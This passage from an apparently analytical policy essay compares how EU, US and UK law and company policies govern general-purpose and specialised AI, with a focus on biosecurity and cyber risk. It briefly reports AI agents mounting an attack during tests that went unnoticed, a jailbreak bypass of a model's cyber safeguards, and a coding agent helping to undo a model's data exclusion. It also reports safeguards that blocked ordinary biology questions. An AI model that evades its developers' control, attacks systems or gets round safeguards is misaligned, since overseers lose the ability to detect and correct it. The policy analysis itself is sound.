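Cyber security has no equivalent of a DNA order, because nobody has to buy a screened material to attack a hospital's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their follow-up essay that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that makes nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable. They use this as an argument against restricting AI, but it also limits what bottleneck controls can do.

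Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is better defence. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than people could, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. AI could help defenders in the same way, at least at large software companies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. Even a few months' delay would be valuable if defenders used it to fix their systems, so temporary restrictions can complement better defence.

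Computer chips are a possible bottleneck for AI research, but the leading developers already own large numbers of them. Regulators who check chip sales also learn little about which experiments a company runs afterwards. Rules on uses don't help much either, because a developer could build a dangerous system before any customer used it.

Liability is another common alternative to rules on models, but it works badly for irreversible harm. It works even less well if, as the legal argument against regulating general models holds, responsibility is so scattered that courts struggle to assign it, because the threat of a lawsuit will then do less to make developers careful. DNA screening avoids this objection because it acts before the harm occurs.

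The disagreement about loss of control is mostly about whether the risk is plausible. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, using the term for cases where an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. They expect a badly behaved system to fail in less important settings long before anyone trusts it with critical ones. The July 2026 incidents partly support this expectation, since both happened during tests. But organisations can only learn from early failures they detect, and OpenAI missed its agents' attack while it was happening.

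### Rules on developers

A regulator could also set rules for the companies that build frontier AI. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this entity governance in their position paper, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They want it to complement rules on models, which work less well when a system's abilities improve after training.

They describe three current sources of such improvement: more computation while the model is answering, better tools and scaffolding, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, when it used extra computation to combine and refine its answers. A test before release could easily miss an improvement that someone discovers months later.

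Rules on developers avoid some of these problems. A regulator could require a company to protect its weights, report serious incidents and monitor internal agents across all its projects, without deciding whether each new model had crossed a threshold. The rules would still apply if the company moved computing power from a restricted model to an unrestricted one, as OpenAI largely did in August 2026. They would suit AI research especially well, because the company is responsible for all of that work.

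They also partly answer the objection that responsibility is scattered. Wang and colleagues note that only a few companies supply the general models that many others depend on, and that they keep some control over the systems they release. Ball's proposal for private auditors also applies to developers, since an auditor can examine a company's security procedures as well as its claims about one model.

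The regulator would still have to decide which companies to cover. Size or spending would identify the leading developers of general-purpose models but miss most developers of biological ones, such as the three students who built Boltz-1. Rules on the original developer would also do little about an outsider who had already downloaded an open-weight model and altered it. DNA screening and data controls could still make it harder for that outsider to make a pathogen, but not to break into computer networks.

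## How laws and company policies treat general and specialised systems

Most laws on advanced AI first select models by their generality and size, and only then address particular dangers such as biological weapons. A specialised model can therefore fall outside these laws, however dangerous it is. Company policies start from the dangers and set thresholds for biology or cyber security, but the companies that write them mostly build general-purpose models. Together, these laws and policies leave out most biological models.

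### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A small company would struggle to apply that definition by itself, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler criterion. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video.

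A common rule of thumb is that training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with a billion weights would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because it is typical for models with about a billion weights trained on large amounts of data. It considered a list of qualifying tasks unworkable because general-purpose models have too many uses. It singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

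The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while a model that falls below the criterion can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The Commission's other examples of specialised models include ones for chess, weather and repairing damaged images, but none for biology.

Evo 2 probably isn't general-purpose under the EU guidelines, because it generates DNA and not language, even though it exceeds the compute threshold. Its largest version has about 40 billion weights and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the rule of thumb gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22 times the threshold. Somebody could still argue that it is versatile enough to qualify as an exception, and the classification by Bengio and colleagues would support that argument. The guidelines aren't binding, and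 only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

For biosecurity, winning that argument would achieve very little. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models have to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They don't have to test for dangerous capabilities. The criterion also covers a great many models, since Epoch AI had identified at least 201 above 10²³ FLOP when the guidelines came out, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

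### Systemic risk under the AI Act

The duties that matter for large-scale harm apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51*, its online copy of the provision, gives two ways for a model to enter this class:

- The model has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
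- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but kept both routes and the 10²⁵ figure. A developer can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but must meet the duties while the Commission decides (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). Releasing a model as open source doesn't remove these duties.

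The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly solves the problem of small but dangerous ones. If a chat model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP turned out to be outstanding at virology, the Commission could designate it. But both routes apply only to general-purpose models, so on the plain wording the Commission couldn't designate an equally dangerous genome model without first showing that it was general. This is the only practical reason to argue about whether a model like Evo 2 meets the definition of general-purpose.

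For models in this class, the *Code of Practice*, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, names four risks that they must always assess. CSET lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The EU therefore decides whom to regulate by how general their models are, and then sets the specific dangers they must test for. A company that builds only biological models would never reach the testing stage.

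Agents are an intermediate case. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, so a customer who builds a research agent on someone else's model has no duties under it. But the model's developer is supposed to consider the software and tools that people will foreseeably connect to the model. This requirement covers ordinary agents reasonably well, but is less effective for an unusual combination invented a year after release.

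People who modify a model become responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This exempts thousands of small businesses that adapt a chatbot for their customers. But an outsider could also tune a model for hacking with 1% of the original computation and stay well below that threshold. Harmful modifications can be very small, as the weekend project on a genome model suggested.

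It is too early to judge how well any of this works. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its full enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Why computation tracks general ability better

The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. It is a decent proxy for general-purpose models, as the results from Ren and colleagues suggested, because a larger training run on the usual mixture of text adds hazardous knowledge along with everything else the model learns.

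Training compute is a weaker guide to a model's danger when developers use different data. Suppose one team spends 10²⁴ FLOP on weather records and another spends the same amount on viral genomes. A compute threshold would treat the two models identically, although only the second is relevant to biosecurity. Similarly, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Including them would have changed the amount of compute very little but could have made the model considerably more dangerous.

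A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, an ability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP two years ago now needs about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The law requires the Commission to update the threshold for such improvements when necessary, but updating it won't help with abilities that a system gains after training.

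Compute thresholds still have a practical advantage that critics sometimes underrate. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, but can test for dangerous capabilities only once there is a model to test. Compute is therefore useful for deciding which general models to examine, though a low figure is not evidence that a biological model is safe.

### The lower threshold for biological models

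President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this problem with a separate threshold for biological models. Developers had to report on safety if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. NTI highlighted this thousandfold gap as a sign of particular concern about biology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the lower threshold remains the clearest attempt to regulate specialised models by training compute.

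A recent AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2.50 an hour to rent, which allows a rough estimate of what the gap meant in money.

| Threshold | Chip-hours needed | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 70,000 | $170,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $170 million |

A well-funded university laboratory could afford the smaller training run, but only a large company or a government could afford the bigger one. The lower threshold therefore applied to developers whom the main one would never have covered. It would have covered Evo 2, whose developers released it about a month after the revocation.

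The 10²³ FLOP threshold would still have missed a lot. RoseTTAFold's training run used far less compute than that, and outside estimates put AlphaFold 3 below the threshold too. The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents was smaller still. Lowering the threshold to cover such models would also cover hundreds of harmless ones from small academic teams.

The word "mainly" creates a different gap. A general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of it spent on DNA and protein sequences, would have had 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of biological training, about as much as Evo 2. But most of its data wouldn't be biological, so the lower threshold wouldn't apply, and its total computation would be only a tenth of the higher one. A better rule would count the computation spent on biological data, whatever else the model learned. An even better rule would count only the computation spent on hazardous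 biological data, such as the data in the upper levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed.

### State laws in the United States

With the federal order gone, states have passed laws on large models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Their developers must publish basic safety information. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

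The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyber attack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
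- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Two of these are close to risks in the EU Code, and the third overlaps with its cyber risk. Both laws exclude specialised biological models, but California's SB 53 does so on three grounds: size, breadth and, for the stricter duties, revenue. If an expert used a genome model to help cause a pandemic, SB 53 would have placed no duty on the model's developer.

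New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same scope. The main difference is that developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois legislators have also addressed frontier AI in SB 315. The state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

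### The federal order of June 2026

Federal policy has moved towards one domain, cyber security. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could submit models for classified tests and give the government up to 30 days' access, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The National Security Agency would run the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

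This comes closer to a capability threshold than anything in the state laws, because the trigger is skill at one dangerous task. It should work better than a compute threshold for a general-purpose model tuned for hacking, since tuning adds little computation but a lot of skill. Because the benchmarks are secret, however, outsiders can't judge where the line is or whether the government applies it consistently.

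Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order also disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. Ten days later, the government used a different legal power to take a model off the market.

### Company thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do if a model reaches them. The companies revise these policies often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced three months later.

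| Policy | Thresholds for one field | Thresholds for AI research or autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones | Automated research in key fields, including AI; opportunities for high-stakes sabotage |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry; cyber security | AI self-improvement |
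| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber security | AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control |

Google DeepMind also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which doesn't fit either column very well.

The biological thresholds correspond closely to the floor and the ceiling. OpenAI's lower level, "High", covers models that could help people with basic training create a known threat. Its upper level, "Critical", includes models that could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic also separates known weapons from novel ones. Both companies therefore think a general-purpose model might eventually raise the ceiling, which Sandbrink mostly associated with specialised tools.

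The research thresholds concern consequences that spread across fields. At OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, a model would help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At the Critical level, it would fully automate AI research, or make a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's own figures for 2026 suggest that the High level is at least close. OpenAI's framework treats autonomy over long periods as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it, which looks like an omission after the attack on Hugging Face.

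Anthropic's published thresholds don't include one for cyber capabilities, yet the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities. This was probably sensible, but it shows that outsiders can't fully predict what a company will do from its published thresholds.

### Why a domain threshold affects the whole model

When a general-purpose model reaches a threshold in one field, some of the resulting controls can apply only to that field. For example, a company can add a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous biology questions, without restricting questions about tax law. It can also give vetted scientists access to the blocked abilities.

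Security can't be divided by domain, because a model's knowledge of virology and its knowledge of tax law are stored in the same weights. Protecting one means protecting both. Delaying a release also withholds the whole model from everyone. Possible cyber capabilities prompted OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, but the restrictions applied to internal work with the model generally.

The choice between general and domain-specific rules is partly a choice about what triggers them. A rule triggered by a single capability can still have broad effects, and the most demanding safeguards for general-purpose models usually work this way. This weakens the complaint that domain thresholds are too narrow to deal with general-purpose AI. It also means that a false alarm about one capability can burden millions of people who never use it.

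### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most prominent example is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which followed the same pattern but involved a law rather than a company threshold. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both use the same underlying model, with strong cyber safeguards in Fable 5 and fewer in Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

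On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users who wanted Fable 5 for translation or chemistry homework lost access because of a concern about hacking. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days.

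The accounts agree that this started because Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. CyberScoop reports that this alarmed the administration. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also describes export controls and the later return of access.

The severity of the bypass is less certain, because most of the published technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. The company says that the technique led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. It also says that less capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, whatever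 else the model could do.

Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's objection that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That criticism seems fair if any narrow bypass is enough for a recall, since the company also concedes that no model is likely to resist every bypass. The government could reply that it had days to judge a model that, without its safeguards, was exceptionally good at cyber attacks, and that a short suspension was reasonable while it looked more closely. That reply would be stronger if officials had published their reasoning.

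The eventual fix was much narrower than the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which sounds a lot like the preclearance that the June order had disclaimed.

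Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses on four points: how much they add to existing tools, how many harmful tasks they unlock, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. By the company's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. A standard like this would help most if governments adopted it before the next dispute and someone other than the developer did the scoring.

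Fable 5's biological safeguards initially blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August cut those false blocks by about 85%, according to the Hindustan Times, and in September Anthropic began to widen access for vetted professionals. Developers can evidently adjust safeguards limited to one field without withdrawing the model, although users still have legitimate questions blocked in the meantime.

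### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The United Kingdom has funded work in biology without writing rules for biological models. In October 2026, it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in computing, model credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says that the lab will be an independent non-profit. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

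The lab's tasks don't include approving models or setting thresholds, so it isn't a regulator. It tries to build the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor favour, but unlike their approach, it depends heavily on frontier AI. Google DeepMind aims to provide both general and specialised science models, and the British company Basecamp Research will contribute its own biological models. Better detection would help against a pathogen even if someone designed it with a tool that no law covers.

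The lab relies on companies for most of its declared resources, so it may find it hard to criticise their models. That matters less while its job is research, and the government already has a separate body, the AI Security Institute, for testing frontier models. Reid reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the same announcement included extra funding for the institute, slightly more than the government's contribution to the lab.

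### Which systems fall outside every regime

AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 appear to fall outside all the current regimes described here. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold 3 but applies its framework mainly to its general-purpose Gemini models, and the Arc Institute, the non-profit research organisation behind Evo 2, isn't one of the three companies. The developers of both models took some precautions voluntarily, but no statute or order in the table would require the maker of a more dangerous successor to do the same unless that successor was general-purpose.

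The other three systems are mostly covered through the model inside them. The main exceptions are small models, customers who build agents, and outsiders who tune an open-weight model with little computation. The entries are approximate, and those for the 2023 order show what it would have covered if it had stayed in force.

| System | EU AI Act | California and New York | US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Company thresholds | US order of 2023 (revoked) |
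|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Probably outside | Probably below the threshold |
| Evo 2 | Probably outside, because it doesn't generate language | Outside | Outside | Outside | Covered by the lower biological threshold |
| General chat model, no tools | Covered, with safety duties normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered above 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered if its cyber skill is advanced | Covered if one of the three companies built it | Covered above 10²⁶ FLOP |
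| Frontier research agent | Model covered, but not a customer who builds the agent | Model covered above 10²⁶ FLOP | Model covered if its cyber skill is advanced | Covered, including by thresholds for AI research | Model covered above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| General model tuned for cyber security | Original model covered, but usually not an outsider's small modification | Covered above 10²⁶ FLOP, including tuning | The main target | Covered by cyber thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Covered above 10²⁶ FLOP |

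## How to compare the two when setting priorities

Closing a gap in the law is not always the best way to spend money. No law covers Evo 2, but a rule for models like it might prevent less harm than a few more auditors at DNA companies would. To find out which would prevent more, a regulator has to compare very different kinds of controls.

Which control to adopt first depends on how much harm each one prevents for its cost. Which systems need the strictest control is a separate question, and it depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it. A city might buy smoke alarms for its houses before it does anything about its only fuel depot, because alarms are cheap and house fires are common. It would still set much stricter rules for the depot than for any house.

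The two answers may differ in biology too. According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, the most immediate misuse risk is that chatbots and open biological tools lower barriers for inexperienced people, but the most severe long-term threat is AI-assisted design of pathogens. A government that agreed could spend first on reducing misuse by inexperienced people and still reserve its toughest rules for systems that design pathogens.

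### Seven criteria

A simple formula covers the question of order:

priority = expected loss × share of that loss the control prevents ÷ cost of the control

Expected loss is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1% annual chance of 100,000 deaths counts as 1,000 deaths a year. The staff and money a control requires count against it, as does any useful research it stops or delays. Seven criteria help fill in the formula and decide how strict a control should be. The entries for the two kinds of system are rough.

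| Criterion | What it helps to estimate | Specialised biological model | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the worst outcome | Expected loss, strictness | Possibly a pandemic, though data on the relevant traits is scarce | Possibly a pandemic, major cyber attacks or loss of control |
| Number of domains affected | Expected loss | One | Many |
| Reversibility | Strictness | Low once the weights are public | Low once the weights are public or stolen |
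| Whether another tool would serve instead | Share prevented | Often | Often, where open-weight models are close behind |
| Whether a bottleneck exists | Share prevented | Yes, at DNA synthesis | In biology, but not in cyber security |
| Cost to beneficial research | Cost | Falls mainly on biologists | Falls on almost every field |
| Enforceability | Share prevented | Hard, with many small developers | Easier, with a few large developers |

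Because the formula multiplies its terms, a control that prevents none of the loss gets a priority of zero. If a regulator instead gave each criterion a mark out of five and added up the marks, high marks for severity and breadth could put a control that nobody can enforce at the top of the list.

The main argument for general controls is the number of domains they cover. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* says AI speeds up work in biology, chemistry and "all other technical domains nearly simultaneously". But a domain should count only if faster work there would bring real harm closer. Where scarce data or laboratory work limits progress, as it often does in biology, a general control prevents less harm than the number of domains suggests.

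A control on one model also prevents little if would-be attackers can switch to another. If nine in ten would switch, even a perfect control stops only one in ten. Switching weakens rules on Evo 2, which other public models already outperform on relevant tasks, and it affects rules on general-purpose models too. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says her team found open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier models in capability, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

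Regulators can easily underestimate how much a rule harms research because nobody sees the treatments it prevented. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes a biotech company that used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry DNA into the brain, possibly to treat Huntington's disease. Similar skills might help somebody alter a harmful virus. General-purpose models have the same problem. Axios reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, but that Anthropic doesn't make this capability generally available in its most capable model.

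Controls, like harms, differ in how easily they can be reversed. A government can lift a rule that turns out to be too strict, but nobody can recall a model's weights after release. A dangerous model that is about to become public may therefore deserve attention before a problem that has a higher priority score but will be just as easy to fix next year.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that AI could cause harm in five domains, each with an expected loss of 10 units. A general control that costs 20 cuts the loss in every domain by 20%, which prevents 10 units of loss, or 0.5 per unit of cost. A narrow control that costs 2 halves the loss in one domain, which prevents 5 units, or 2.5 per unit of cost. The narrow control should therefore come first.

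This leaves out unforeseen harm and harm that spreads across domains, which provide the best argument for general controls. Suppose such harm adds 60 to the expected loss and the general control cuts this added harm by 20% too. It now prevents 22 units, or 1.1 per unit of cost. The narrow control still comes first, although the general one prevents more than four times as much harm in total.

Suppose research agents can get around most of the narrow control, so that it cuts its domain's loss by only 5%. It then prevents half a unit of loss, or 0.25 per unit of cost, and the general control now prevents more per unit of cost.

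| Assumptions | Harm the general control prevents | Per unit of cost | Harm the narrow control prevents | Per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five known domains only | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| With 60 of unforeseen or cross-domain harm | 22 | 1.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| With agents that weaken the narrow control | 22 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The values at which the ranking changes are more useful than the results, because nobody can measure unforeseen harm, which the second row puts at 60. With everything else in that row unchanged, the two controls would tie if unforeseen harm rose to 200, if the narrow control's effect fell from 50% to 22%, or if the general control's cost fell from 20 to 8.8, at which point it too would prevent 2.5 per unit of cost.

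A regulator that can afford both controls should usually adopt both, starting with the one that prevents more expected loss per unit of cost. Their benefits overlap slightly. In the second row, the narrow control leaves 105 of the original 110 units of expected loss, so the general control then prevents 21 units instead of 22.

### Which safeguards resemble each case

DNA screening comes closest to being a narrow control that stays effective, because it works outside the AI system. But even this control could weaken, since an AI agent might help a buyer avoid detection. The Belfer Center considers physical bottlenecks important but weakening, partly because of insiders and sellers that don't screen orders. It recommends screening every order longer than 50 DNA letters and licensing sensitive laboratory equipment.

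Safeguards built into an open biological model, such as the data exclusion that a coding agent helped to partly undo, resemble the narrow control that agents weaken in the example. Relying on a tool being hard to use is similar, because agents such as those in RAND's tests can partly overcome that difficulty. However, the example's drop from 50% to 5% is much steeper than any that researchers have measured, and if the drop were only to 30%, the narrow control would still rank ahead.

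General controls vary much more in cost than the example suggests. A licence for every frontier model would need a large expert staff and could delay useful products, so it resembles the control that costs 20. Requiring a few large developers to protect their weights, monitor their internal agents and report incidents would probably cost far less, though it might also prevent less. If it prevented 11 units at a cost of 4, it would prevent 2.75 units per unit of cost, more than the narrow control. The choice of control therefore matters at least as much as the choice between general and specialised systems.

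*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) tries to rank real safeguards and also ends up with a mixture. Its leading options include removing hazardous information from models, filtering the inputs and outputs of biological tools, paying people to find safety flaws, and enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment. It judges options by feasibility and impact, which are close to the formula's terms for cost and the share prevented.

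### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

For biology, researchers have begun to replace invented numbers with forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first as things stood and then under various assumptions about AI.

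| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, about nine tenths of the increase. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year, and more for a larger epidemic.

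Those figures need a lot of caution. The safeguards in the last row included protection against jailbreaks and a requirement to keep frontier models' weights private. Open-weight models are now widely available, so the real effect could be much smaller. The row also combines a control on general-purpose models with a bottleneck control, so a regulator can't use it to decide which to fund first. It is also odd that the experts raised their forecast more for a high score on a written test than for a scenario in which half of non-experts could make a virus. They may have read the test score as a sign of much wider abilities, or the medians may just be noisy.

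By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test, a result most participants had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the forecasts would now put the annual risk at 1.5%, but other evidence suggests that this result alone shouldn't raise the estimate that far.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 people forecast the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. They expected 27% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was only 0.3%, even though o3 had already passed the test, and it fell to 0.2% when 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial results. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions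 of a major outbreak, so the comparison is loose, but experts may have been too quick to infer a high risk of disaster from test scores.

### From capability to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks one scenario into steps that a regulator can examine separately. He considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

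- how many people there are of each type, such as those with a doctorate in laboratory biology
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share of those would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to do the technical work rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, partly because he thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase he values at about $100 billion. Eleven reviewers who made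 their own estimates also started at 2,000 deaths a year, but their figure with AI was 8,000.

Only part of that $100 billion can count as the benefit of a new safeguard. A control that removed a tenth of the added risk would be worth about $10 billion a year if AI reached both abilities, and nothing if it reached neither. A regulator would have to multiply by the chance that AI reaches them, then subtract whatever existing safeguards already achieve. Even a control worth 1% of the total, or $1 billion a year, could justify hiring many auditors.

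The estimates also help compare general and specialised systems. Coaching in laboratory work and planning would mainly come from a general-purpose model. Righetti also considers a case in which, in addition to this coaching, AI or other tools help to discover new viruses that could cause epidemics, which is closer to what people fear from specialised models. Expected deaths then rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. Virus discovery therefore adds three times as many expected deaths as coaching does, but this estimate assumes that the coaching is already available. Virus discovery also seems further away, because there is little data on how well viruses spread.

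These results support early action on the laboratory barriers that general-purpose models might lower, together with stricter limits on any system that could help find new pandemic viruses. They support this only weakly because Righetti's ranges are very wide. His 90% range for annual deaths with coaching runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

### Nine safeguards and different attackers

The best control also depends on who the attacker is. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (Guerra et al., RAND, 2026) recommends nine mitigations, which fall into four groups. The table pairs them with the attackers they seem most likely to affect.

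| Group | Number of mitigations | Attackers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Individuals with few resources or little expertise |
| Screen biological products and their buyers | 1 | The same individuals, and groups without their own suppliers |
| Detect misuse by monitoring AI use and sharing warning signs | 2 | Attackers who get around restrictions |
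| Deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response | 3 | States and well-funded groups |

Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but wouldn't slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. A state could train its own model, synthesise its own DNA and employ its own virologists. It might still hold back if it expected others to trace the attack, or if a rapid response would make the attack pointless.

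One problem with putting specialised models first is that the experts best able to use them are also best able to get around restrictions. Restrictions would probably be most effective against moderately skilled attackers, such as a small group with one or two trained biologists. This group may be important, but a regulator should not count the danger from state programmes when estimating what the restrictions would prevent.

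The screening mitigation and the three deterrence mitigations apply equally to general and specialised AI, and could work just as well if the attacker used no AI. RAND adds that several of the nine mitigations lose their effect if the United States acts alone, so their priority in one country depends on what other countries do.

The strategy targets disasters far larger than those in the forecasts. In a RAND podcast, the host and Guerra say it is meant for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. RAND's scenarios therefore start at roughly 70 million deaths, about 700 times the minimum in the survey by Williams and colleagues. A safeguard that stops small outbreaks may do little against the largest ones, so a regulator shouldn't apply the forecast 90% reduction to both.

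There is much more published work on what safeguards might prevent than on what they would cost. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* starts to fill that gap. It reports on a May 2026 workshop where 15 policy experts worked through the resources, measures of success, dependencies and trade-offs for each of a set of mitigations.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

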